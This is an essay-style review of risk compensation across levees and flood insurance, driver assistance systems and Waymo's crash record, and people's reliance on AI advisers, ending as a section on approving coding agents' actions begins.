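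In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), Ding, Lin and colleagues looked for the levee effect nationwide by combining records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of land-use data. They aligned the records by the year each levee was built and compared urban growth behind it with growth in the surrounding county. In their own account of the work, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, they report that towns expanded faster on the protected land after construction, and that this acceleration was greater than in the county as a whole. The effect was strongest in the central and western states, though in some counties growth slowed after a levee was built.

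Comparing with the county controls for a local boom, but not for a decision to build a levee where planners already wanted a suburb. Ding and colleagues also found that the levee effect had gradually reversed, and suggested that better regulation was responsible. Another possible reason is that the best land behind older levees had filled up. Ding and colleagues measured urban land, not flood losses, so their results don't show how much of the levees' protection was offset by new building.

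Longenecker's results, from tax records of homes in several American counties, differ considerably from place to place. By 2014, about a third of all homes in Sacramento County stood behind levees, and the number of homes in one leveed district, Natomas, had tripled since 2000. In three other counties, the leveed areas' share of total home value stayed steady or fell slightly. At Haikey Creek in Tulsa County, the houses were built before the levee, so the levee cannot have attracted them. Longenecker used homes' 2014 values, sorted by year of construction, and these are a poor guide to what the homes were worth before and after a levee was built.

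### When the insurance rule disappears

People behind a levee may build because they feel safe, but American rules also make building there cheaper. The main zone in the federal flood insurance programme, which dates from 1968, is land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, known as the 100-year floodplain. Owners there generally have to buy flood insurance, and builders have to meet stricter standards. If the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accepts that a levee will hold back the 100-year flood, it accredits the levee and removes the land behind it from the zone, which ends both requirements.

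The change can increase losses because people build more when building is cheaper, and builders may put up houses that water damages more easily. With more vulnerable houses, less than a fivefold increase in property is enough to cancel a fivefold reduction in the chance of a flood. Losing insurance doesn't increase the physical damage, but it leaves families with no way to pay for repairs.

The rule also sets a sharp line, although the risk changes gradually. A house with a 1.1% yearly chance of flooding is inside the zone, while one with a 0.9% chance is outside. In 1980 the head of the federal insurance agency warned that towns were building levees to the 100-year standard solely to get out of the zone. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024) proposes that the line may create the paradox with or without a levee.

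Minot, North Dakota, is Longenecker's clearest example. A 1983 map put much of the city inside the flood zone. In 1995, after engineers had improved the levees and an upstream dam, FEMA shrank the zone to little more than the river channel, and the local newspaper told people to "Go ahead and build." In the strip Longenecker examined across the western part of the valley, nobody had built in the flood zone while the 1983 map was in force. Between 1998 and 2011, builders added about $15 million of homes to the $34 million already there, although safer land was available along the same strip. In the old city centre, people had filled the floodplain before 1950, and the levees mostly protected homes that already existed.

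In 2011 the river carried almost six times the flow the levees were designed for. The flood destroyed or badly damaged about 4,165 homes, at a cost of about $480 million, and only about 2% of homeowners had federal flood insurance. Two years later, engineers doubled their estimate of the 100-year flow. The levees had therefore never given the protection that the 1995 map implied, and people had responded to a partly imaginary safety gain. In the worked example, if the true annual chance of a flood behind the levee were 1 in 50, the expected damage to $500 million of property would be $10 million a year, twice as much as before the levee.

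We cannot tell from Minot how much of the new building was due to the missing insurance requirement and how much to confidence in the levees, because both changed within a few years. Vinnakota (2023) collected levee accreditation dates separately from construction dates to study how levees affect the number of people who buy insurance. Fabian, an economist at Brown University, studied a reform that tied premiums more closely to actual flood risk and found that higher premiums reduced new development. This suggests that cheap insurance had encouraged building in dangerous places, and a rule that removes the need for insurance may also encourage it.

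### When the extra building is worth the risk

Defenders of levees reply that the new building is part of the benefit. Floodplains are flat, fertile and often close to transport, and a levee lets people use them. White himself said that protection could create new production as well as prevent losses. A 2004 study by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, estimated that higher levees on the Mississippi and Illinois rivers would bring five states at least $22 billion a year in economic benefits. About 95% of the benefit would come from development and construction, while the total damage avoided would be about $179 million.

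Longenecker objects that the study did not consider building the same things on safer ground. The reply depends on that comparison. In the example, the extra $400 million of property adds $4 million a year to the expected damage. If building by the river is worth over $4 million a year more to the town than building on the best dry site, the town gains, even with an offset of 100%. If a developer could have built just as profitably on a nearby hill, the town has taken on the extra risk without any benefit.

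In the 1950s, White's group added two conditions, that the people who move in should understand the risk and that the new development should not increase the danger to anyone else. Minot probably failed the first condition, since so few homeowners were insured. The second is hard to meet because a levee that keeps water off one town can send it to another. The Sny levee study found that the levee could raise the water at Hannibal by up to 8 feet. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, estimate that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3% to 4% and lower the value of homes nearby by 1% to 5%. Buyers may pay more for protected homes partly because they no longer have to buy insurance, so the rise in value is not a pure gain.

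The case for a levee is strongest where many people already live. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) modelled the best use of flood protection and found that it should favour densely populated areas and limit sprawl. They also found that policymakers who cannot commit to a long-term plan tend to build too much. A government may say it will not protect an empty floodplain, but it will find it hard to refuse once thousands of people live there. Developers who expect this can build first and wait for the levee.

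## Cars that steer and brake for the driver

Many new cars have partial driving automation, which can hold their speed and lane on a highway with little help from the driver. Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen speed and slows down behind other vehicles, while a second system steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Unlike seat belts and antilock brakes, partial automation does some of the driving, so the driver has to judge how far to trust it.

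Drivers remain responsible for the system's errors. They must watch the road, notice hazards that the sensors miss and take over at once if the automatic steering cuts out, which can happen on a curve or where the lane markings disappear. With Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, drivers have also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

It isn't clear that partial automation makes driving safer. According to *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), people usually discuss these systems as conveniences, but consumers sometimes think of them as safety features. A driver who relaxes because he thinks the car is safer may therefore be responding to a safety improvement that doesn't exist, like the people of Minot who built behind levees weaker than the map implied.

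### Attention over a month of driving

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 29 commuters from the Boston area. Each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks, using Pilot Assist whenever they liked, while cameras recorded what they did. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their highway driving time the drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

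| | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (after one update) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Two weeks later they were more distracted with it, as one would expect if they had come to trust the system. From the start, drivers in group C did other tasks for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist.

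The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% is therefore about nine minutes of distraction, and one or two drivers eating breakfast could account for much of it. Group C's figures are more reliable because it used the system for almost 26 hours over the four weeks, but they show a high level of distraction, not an increase.

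Group C also drove more on highways than the other groups, and its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Either difference, or the new software, could explain why Group C was so distracted. If the training was responsible, the result resembles the Canadian experiment in which drivers took more risks after learning about the benefits of antilock brakes.

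Drivers may also have switched on Pilot Assist because they wanted to eat or pick up a phone. If so, some of the distraction would have happened anyway, and the comparison with manual driving exaggerates how much the system caused. Taking both hands off the wheel was much less common. With Pilot Assist on, group A did so 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. Group C did so no more than 2% of the time in either period, and group B almost never did.

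*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how drivers respond to a system designed to keep them attentive. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car used small turning forces on the wheel to detect whether the driver was holding it. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it sounded increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

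The drivers set off 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. From the first week to the fourth, initial alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated to alarms fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Around the initial alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, they were taking their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

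The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car reacted. In Hedlund's terms, the alerts limited their freedom to compensate, and they used the freedom that remained. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey described this as ordinary learning. If drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, he said, they will do that.

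It is harder to say whether the drivers were in more danger. Long lapses of attention became rarer and short ones more common, which could reduce or increase the overall risk. Mueller and colleagues examined only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, so they could not tell whether drivers paid less attention over a whole trip. Drivers also varied a great deal, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 occasions when the car disabled Autopilot.

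The American regulator, NHTSA, also decided that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States and sent them a software update with more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. According to CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, NHTSA found that some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them. The cars in Mueller and colleagues' study ran software from 2021 and 2022, so the study does not show how drivers respond to the added warnings.

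### From distraction to crashes

A distracted driver whose car helps him steer and brake may still be safer than an attentive driver without that help. Suppose a driver on his own fails to handle 1 hazard in 1,000, and a system handles 95% of hazards and leaves him the rest. If he stays as attentive as before, he and the system together fail to handle only 1 hazard in 20,000. If he becomes distracted and fails to handle 1 in 50 of the hazards left to him, the total returns to 1 in 1,000 and the whole gain is lost, an offset of 100%. With a system that handles 99% of hazards, he would have to fail on 1 in 10 of the rest to lose the whole gain.

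This example is probably too favourable to the system, because it assumes that the hazards left to the driver are no harder to deal with than the ones the system handles. They may be unusual or sudden, and the driver has to respond just after looking up from something else. Counting crashes avoids having to guess how hard these hazards are.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, interpreted early insurance figures as evidence that Nissan's partial automation was preventing crashes, but later research did not support this. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with automatic braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without, and that partial automation brought no additional benefit. For BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to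 2017, automatic braking reduced these claims by 13%, and partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Insurance claims could hide a real benefit of partial automation. According to IIHS, they do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, and minor low-speed collisions far outnumber the highway crashes that partial automation might prevent. *Convenience or safety system?* therefore used police reports to compare the same models on the highways that manufacturers designed the systems for. IIHS still found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

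These results do not show how much distraction offset the system's safety benefit, because the studies do not estimate how many crashes the system would prevent if drivers stayed as attentive as before. Distraction may have cancelled a real benefit, or the system may have had little benefit to begin with. The newest car compared was a 2019 model, so later systems could be better or worse.

### Automatic emergency braking

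Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. Unlike partial automation, it does not take over normal driving tasks, and it works the same whether or not the driver trusts it. Edmunds, an American car-buying guide, reports that it is so unobtrusive in normal driving that most people leave it on. We should therefore expect little compensation, as with electronic stability control.

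The driverless-taxi company Waymo says in safety data updated in 2026 that emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by about 50%. It says these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so if emergency braking changed nothing else, total crashes would fall by about an eighth.

Insurance claims fell by 8% for Nissan and 13% for BMW, which is close to that figure. If drivers had responded to emergency braking by taking many more risks, they should have had more crashes of other kinds, and claims should have fallen by much less. This suggests that they did not, though it is only a rough check because insurance claims and crashes measure different things.

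### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to become distracted, but the company that runs it can still respond to a good safety record by putting more cars on the road or sending them into harder conditions. The company is like the manager in the refund example, who sees the failure rate and decides how much work to hand over.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its mileage with its published figures to the end of December 2025, and counts crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault. The human crash rates are for the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

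| | Miles to December 2025 | Miles to June 2026 | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 million | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco area | 53.5 million | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 million | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 10.7 million | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
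| Atlanta | – | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 170.7 million | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The 95% figure compares about 3 crashes with the roughly 58 expected at the human rate, so it is less precise than it looks. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report. Some recent serious crashes could therefore be missing from the count.

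Waymo expanded quickly as this record grew. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 it was providing over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo taxis operated in 15 American cities and that service in Las Vegas had only just begun.

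A taxi company would want to expand anyway, so this growth alone is not evidence of risk compensation, though the record probably makes expansion easier. Some large cities are still reluctant to admit Waymo, and Infobae reports that the company hopes its figures will help persuade sceptics.

So far the extra driving has not made Waymo's results noticeably worse. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million total miles, and the same figure at 271 million. Both figures cover all miles driven to date, so the older miles could hide a small recent drop in safety. But more than a third of the 271 million miles were new, so a sharp drop would have changed the figure.

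Waymo's record does not yet cover all the conditions it might expand into. Waymo has driven some miles on freeways but not enough to analyse, so its published comparison includes only ordinary streets. None of the five cities has much snow. Freeways have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any driving environment, according to Mueller and colleagues, so more freeway driving would not necessarily increase the risk per mile. But crashes there happen at higher speeds, so a fault that causes a dent on a city street could kill someone on a freeway.

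Waymo decides when a new version of its software is ready by testing it against the company's own criteria. It says it uses its crash record to check this process after the cars are in service, rather than to define what is safe enough. A good record on warm city streets is therefore some evidence that the process works, but it does not directly show how the cars will perform in snow.

### Who has checked the record

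The method behind Waymo's figures has been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat its calculations.

The most important outside check is a July 2026 IIHS study. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police, so comparing the two sets of records directly would make Waymo look worse than it is. To avoid this, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), they kept only 22%, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving itself with nobody at the wheel.

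Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but the study covered 2021 to 2024, and its 50 million miles are less than a fifth of Waymo's current total. The mileage data also came from Waymo.

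The results varied between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the 35% figure. If San Franciscans report few minor crashes, the human rate will look lower than it is. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison because people are more likely to report them.

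Critics quoted by Infobae say that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so its advantage may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. In research with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo reports that over 25 million miles it had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. But some drivers of those newer cars would still have been drunk or distracted, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

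Outsiders cannot make even these comparisons for other companies, which have to report crashes but, as ConsumerAffairs notes, do not have to publish comparable mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that would normally have been reported to the police, but it could not calculate a rate for either company without the distances driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

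### Whether total harm has fallen

Crash studies of partial automation show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. Waymo's crash rate per mile is much lower than that of human drivers, but its effect on the total number of crashes also depends on how many miles its cars drive and who, if anyone, would otherwise have driven them. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have two or three injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. But Waymo's crashes add to the total if its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home, as do crashes on some of the miles its cars drive empty between passengers.

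Whether Waymo reduces total crashes depends on the share of its miles that replace miles people would have driven. At the rates in the table, total injury crashes fall as long as that share is above 18% (0.67 ÷ 3.77). Many passengers would presumably have taken an ordinary taxi or driven themselves, so Waymo has probably reduced total injury crashes where it operates. The required share would be higher if taxi drivers are safer than average, but Waymo says there are no public data that would show this. Waymo is wrong to argue that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised the amount of driving by over 80%, because any extra miles would add crashes if its cars replaced no human driving.

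No such estimate is possible for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and its results for serious injuries are not a substitute because they leave out freeways.

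## People who work with a more accurate AI adviser

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person, such as the reviewer in the refund example. Economists have modelled how far that person's effort might fall as the advice improves, and experiments with recruiters, translators and people solving puzzles have tested parts of the idea.

### Why an employer might want a less reliable AI

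*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who has both a worker and an AI looking for the right decision. The AI finds it with probability E, at no extra cost. The worker has to make an effort, and chooses how hard to search before she knows whether the AI has succeeded. Her search matters only if the AI fails, so a better AI gives her less reason to search.

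Suppose finding the right decision is worth $0.80 to the worker, and finding it with probability e costs her e²/2 dollars in effort. The AI fails in a share 1 - E of cases, so she maximizes 0.8(1 - E)e - e²/2 by choosing e = 0.8(1 - E). Without an AI, she solves 80% of cases. With an AI that solves half of them, she solves only 40% of the rest, and together they solve 70% of all cases.

| Solved by the AI | Share of the rest that the worker solves | Solved in total | Total if she searched as hard as before | Offset |
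|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% | 80% | |
| 25% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 300% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 200% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% | 98% | 40% |

In this example the employer does worse with a mediocre AI than with none, and breaks even only when the AI solves 75% of cases. The employer would prefer an AI that solves 10% of cases to one that solves 50%, because the worker would search harder and together they would solve about 75%. A very good AI is still worth having, even though the worker hardly contributes.

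The worker is no worse off, since she saves effort. The employer loses because, in the model, he gains nothing from the effort she saves. If she could spend the saved time on other work, he might prefer the better AI.

An employer can also keep the worker's effort up by giving her the final decision. She then has more reason to search, because she can choose the option she likes best, but she may not choose the one the employer would prefer. Athey and colleagues give the examples of a truck driver who takes a detour to have lunch in a friend's town and a hiring manager who discriminates. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an employer biases towards options the worker dislikes so that she will work to avoid them. Athey puts the conclusion more mildly in a 2020 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, saying that organizations need to change how they motivate people when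 AI does part of their jobs.

The result depends on the worker choosing her effort in advance. If the AI reliably marked the cases it could not solve, she could search as hard as before on those cases alone, and the total would match the fourth column. Real advisers often give wrong answers that look right, so the worker has to make an effort just to discover that the AI has failed.

### Recruiters with good and bad advice

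In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. He paid their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each candidate's math skills were good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

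He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, whose recommendations were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on 12 applications with feedback. The table gives the results for the other 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

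| | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% AI | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% AI | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Near-perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, and followed its advice more often, but they didn't make more correct decisions. Recruiters with the worse AI did one point better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was close to significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments) on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence. Dell'Acqua concluded that getting the best result from a person and an AI together may require a lower-quality AI.

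The time figures partly support this conclusion. Recruiters spent less time with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, as risk compensation predicts. But those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so "asleep" is too strong a word. The group with the 75% AI was the outlier, taking 50% longer than the group with no AI. Recruiters in all the groups opened nearly the same number of sections of an application.

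Lower effort doesn't explain the disappointing accuracy well. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time without a recruiter. The recruiters reduced that to 74% by rejecting its advice. The rates in the table imply that they rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, correcting about 8 mistakes but replacing about 18 right answers with wrong ones. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it 15% of the time, even though they knew it was almost never wrong.

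Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that people who make the effort always get the right answer, but his recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI. They were therefore poorly equipped to correct a system that was right 85% of the time. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the AI that was right 75% of the time but worse with the near-perfect AI, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

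Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to the praise rather than to the percentage.

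The HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua worked, still presents the study as foundational, but the study used prediction programs that predate current AI systems. Software engineers had written them for an experiment published in 2020. The programs only recommended whether to interview a candidate. A current chatbot can also give reasons, which may make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive.

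### When less effort is sensible

It is sensible for a person to put less effort into reviewing an AI's answers when the AI is right more often than she would be and she cannot tell which answers are wrong. Reviewing less leaves her worse off when she could have caught the remaining errors and catching them would have been worth the time. Even an AI that is better than its reviewer on average may make some mistakes that she would easily notice, so she may do best to check a few kinds of case closely and accept the AI's answers in the rest.

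Checking an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and she corrects half of its errors. That raises accuracy by half a percentage point, but if she also rejects one in every 200 of its right answers, she loses almost all of that gain. As the AI improves, she needs to be more certain before overruling it.

People sometimes overrule an AI when they have little chance of being right. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people reject advice to protect their image. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Participants who were given a reason to worry about their image followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was about 2.7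 points lower, at 78.2%. Replacing that share of the AI's answers with their own would be expected to lower accuracy by almost exactly this amount (4.5 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 2.7).

Workers may also choose the wrong amount of effort because they misjudge the AI. For example, a worker who believes an AI is right 99% of the time, when it is right only 90% of the time, will skip worthwhile checks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such mistakes determine whether a better AI improves the joint result.

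### Cognitive surrender

More recent experiments have used chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from using a tool such as a calculator for one part of a problem while still thinking about the whole.

The two Wharton School researchers gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, so the model's age matters little.

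In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot consulted it just over half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which its answer was right and 31.5% of those for which it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates the harm. Many people would have given wrong answers anyway, since participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The chatbot's errors reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while its right answers raised it by about 25. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people without it. It would have had to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time to leave them worse off on average, provided they still treated it the same way.

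The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who are confident in their answers have little reason to check them. People with the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. The chatbot raised their confidence by more than their accuracy. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

These experiments show that people often fail to notice when an AI is wrong, but they don't show that people try less as the AI improves. The chatbot's accuracy changed from puzzle to puzzle, and nobody told participants how reliable it was. Many had probably found chatbots reliable for such questions before. If so, it was reasonable for them to accept the answers. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

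### When errors become rare

Errors are harder to catch when an AI is wrong once in a hundred times than when it is wrong half the time, because people are bad at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people sorted items that did or did not contain a target. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, with targets in 10% of items, the average person missed more than half of them, and combining several people's judgements did not help. If each reviewer misses most errors, a majority vote will usually miss them too.

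The same tendency would weaken a review like the one in the refund example, although the participants were not checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 40%. The rate of uncaught errors then falls from 1% to 0.6%, instead of the 0.2% the company expected, so the reviewer's lower catch rate offsets half of the expected improvement.

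Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's result that, if an employer pays for accuracy, the payment needed to keep someone checking rises in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking an answer at $1 and catches every error in the answers she checks. She needs a bonus of at least $20 per error found if 5% of answers are wrong, $100 if 1% are wrong and $1,000 if 0.1% are wrong. With a smaller bonus, she does better by approving everything without checking.

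*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a payment scheme that would keep people working at limited cost even when the AI is almost perfect. In practice, an employer might deliberately add errors to the answers the reviewer checks. If 5% of the answers contained an added error, a $20 bonus would again be enough, and she would see errors often enough to keep looking for them.

### Better AI and better results

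In some kinds of work, a better AI improves the joint result. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI. The models were trained with different amounts of computing power, which is a rough guide to how capable they are. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. They may have been less able to improve on the model's work, so they would have lost little by accepting more of it.

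*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up on other kinds of work, describes an experiment with over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time participants took by 8%. The models' own work improved with computing power, but unlike in the earlier study, the quality of the work people did with their help stayed the same.

The study's explanation is that people stop once their work reaches a fixed standard. This resembles Wilde's target level of risk, except that the target is quality and people use the improvement in the AI to finish sooner. Measured by quality alone, the offset would be about 100%, but the time saved is a real benefit, and the work did not get worse. The result would be the same if people tried just as hard but could not recognize the better parts of a model's work, or edited them out.

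### What makes people check

Shaw and Nave tested a remedy in an experiment with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

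With payment and feedback, the share of people who consulted the chatbot and rejected its answer when it was wrong rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they became better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all of it. The experiment cannot show whether payment or feedback had the larger effect.

Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they consulted. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy at least as much as before, by about 19 percentage points instead of 12. The remedy had improved their unaided reasoning so much that a chatbot that was wrong about half the time no longer helped on average.

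Money had a similar effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When participants could earn money, they asked for AI advice much less often, and when they could not avoid the advice, they overruled it more often and gave more correct answers. But the AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so any incentive to overrule it was bound to help. With an adviser as good as Dell'Acqua's 85% accurate AI, the same incentive could make people less accurate.

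A bonus may work better if it targets the cases where human judgement is likely to add most. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people and AI performed better together under such a bonus. But participants found this more mentally demanding and completed fewer tasks, so an employer would have to weigh the reduction in errors against the lower output.

Asking people to think harder has had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people question an AI's writing plan. People prompted about the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people given "what if" prompts did so most often. The difference was small (a Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). The assumptions group also had the lowest reported adjusted accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its low rate of overlooked errors.

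Making answers easier to check may be more promising than urging people to check them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two best guesses instead of a single answer. Analysis of individual questions suggests that the guesses helped when they made the right answer quick to confirm, for example by pointing people to the relevant part of a long text. They didn't help when confirming an answer took more work than people had put into their own first answer, or when a plausible wrong guess distracted them from careful reasoning.

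## Coding agents and the approval of their actions

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, changes them, runs commands and tests the result. An AI adviser's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent can act by itself. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so it matters whether the agent needs a person's approval before it acts.

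Most of the evidence on how people answer such requests concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American AI company Anthropic, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

### Asking permission

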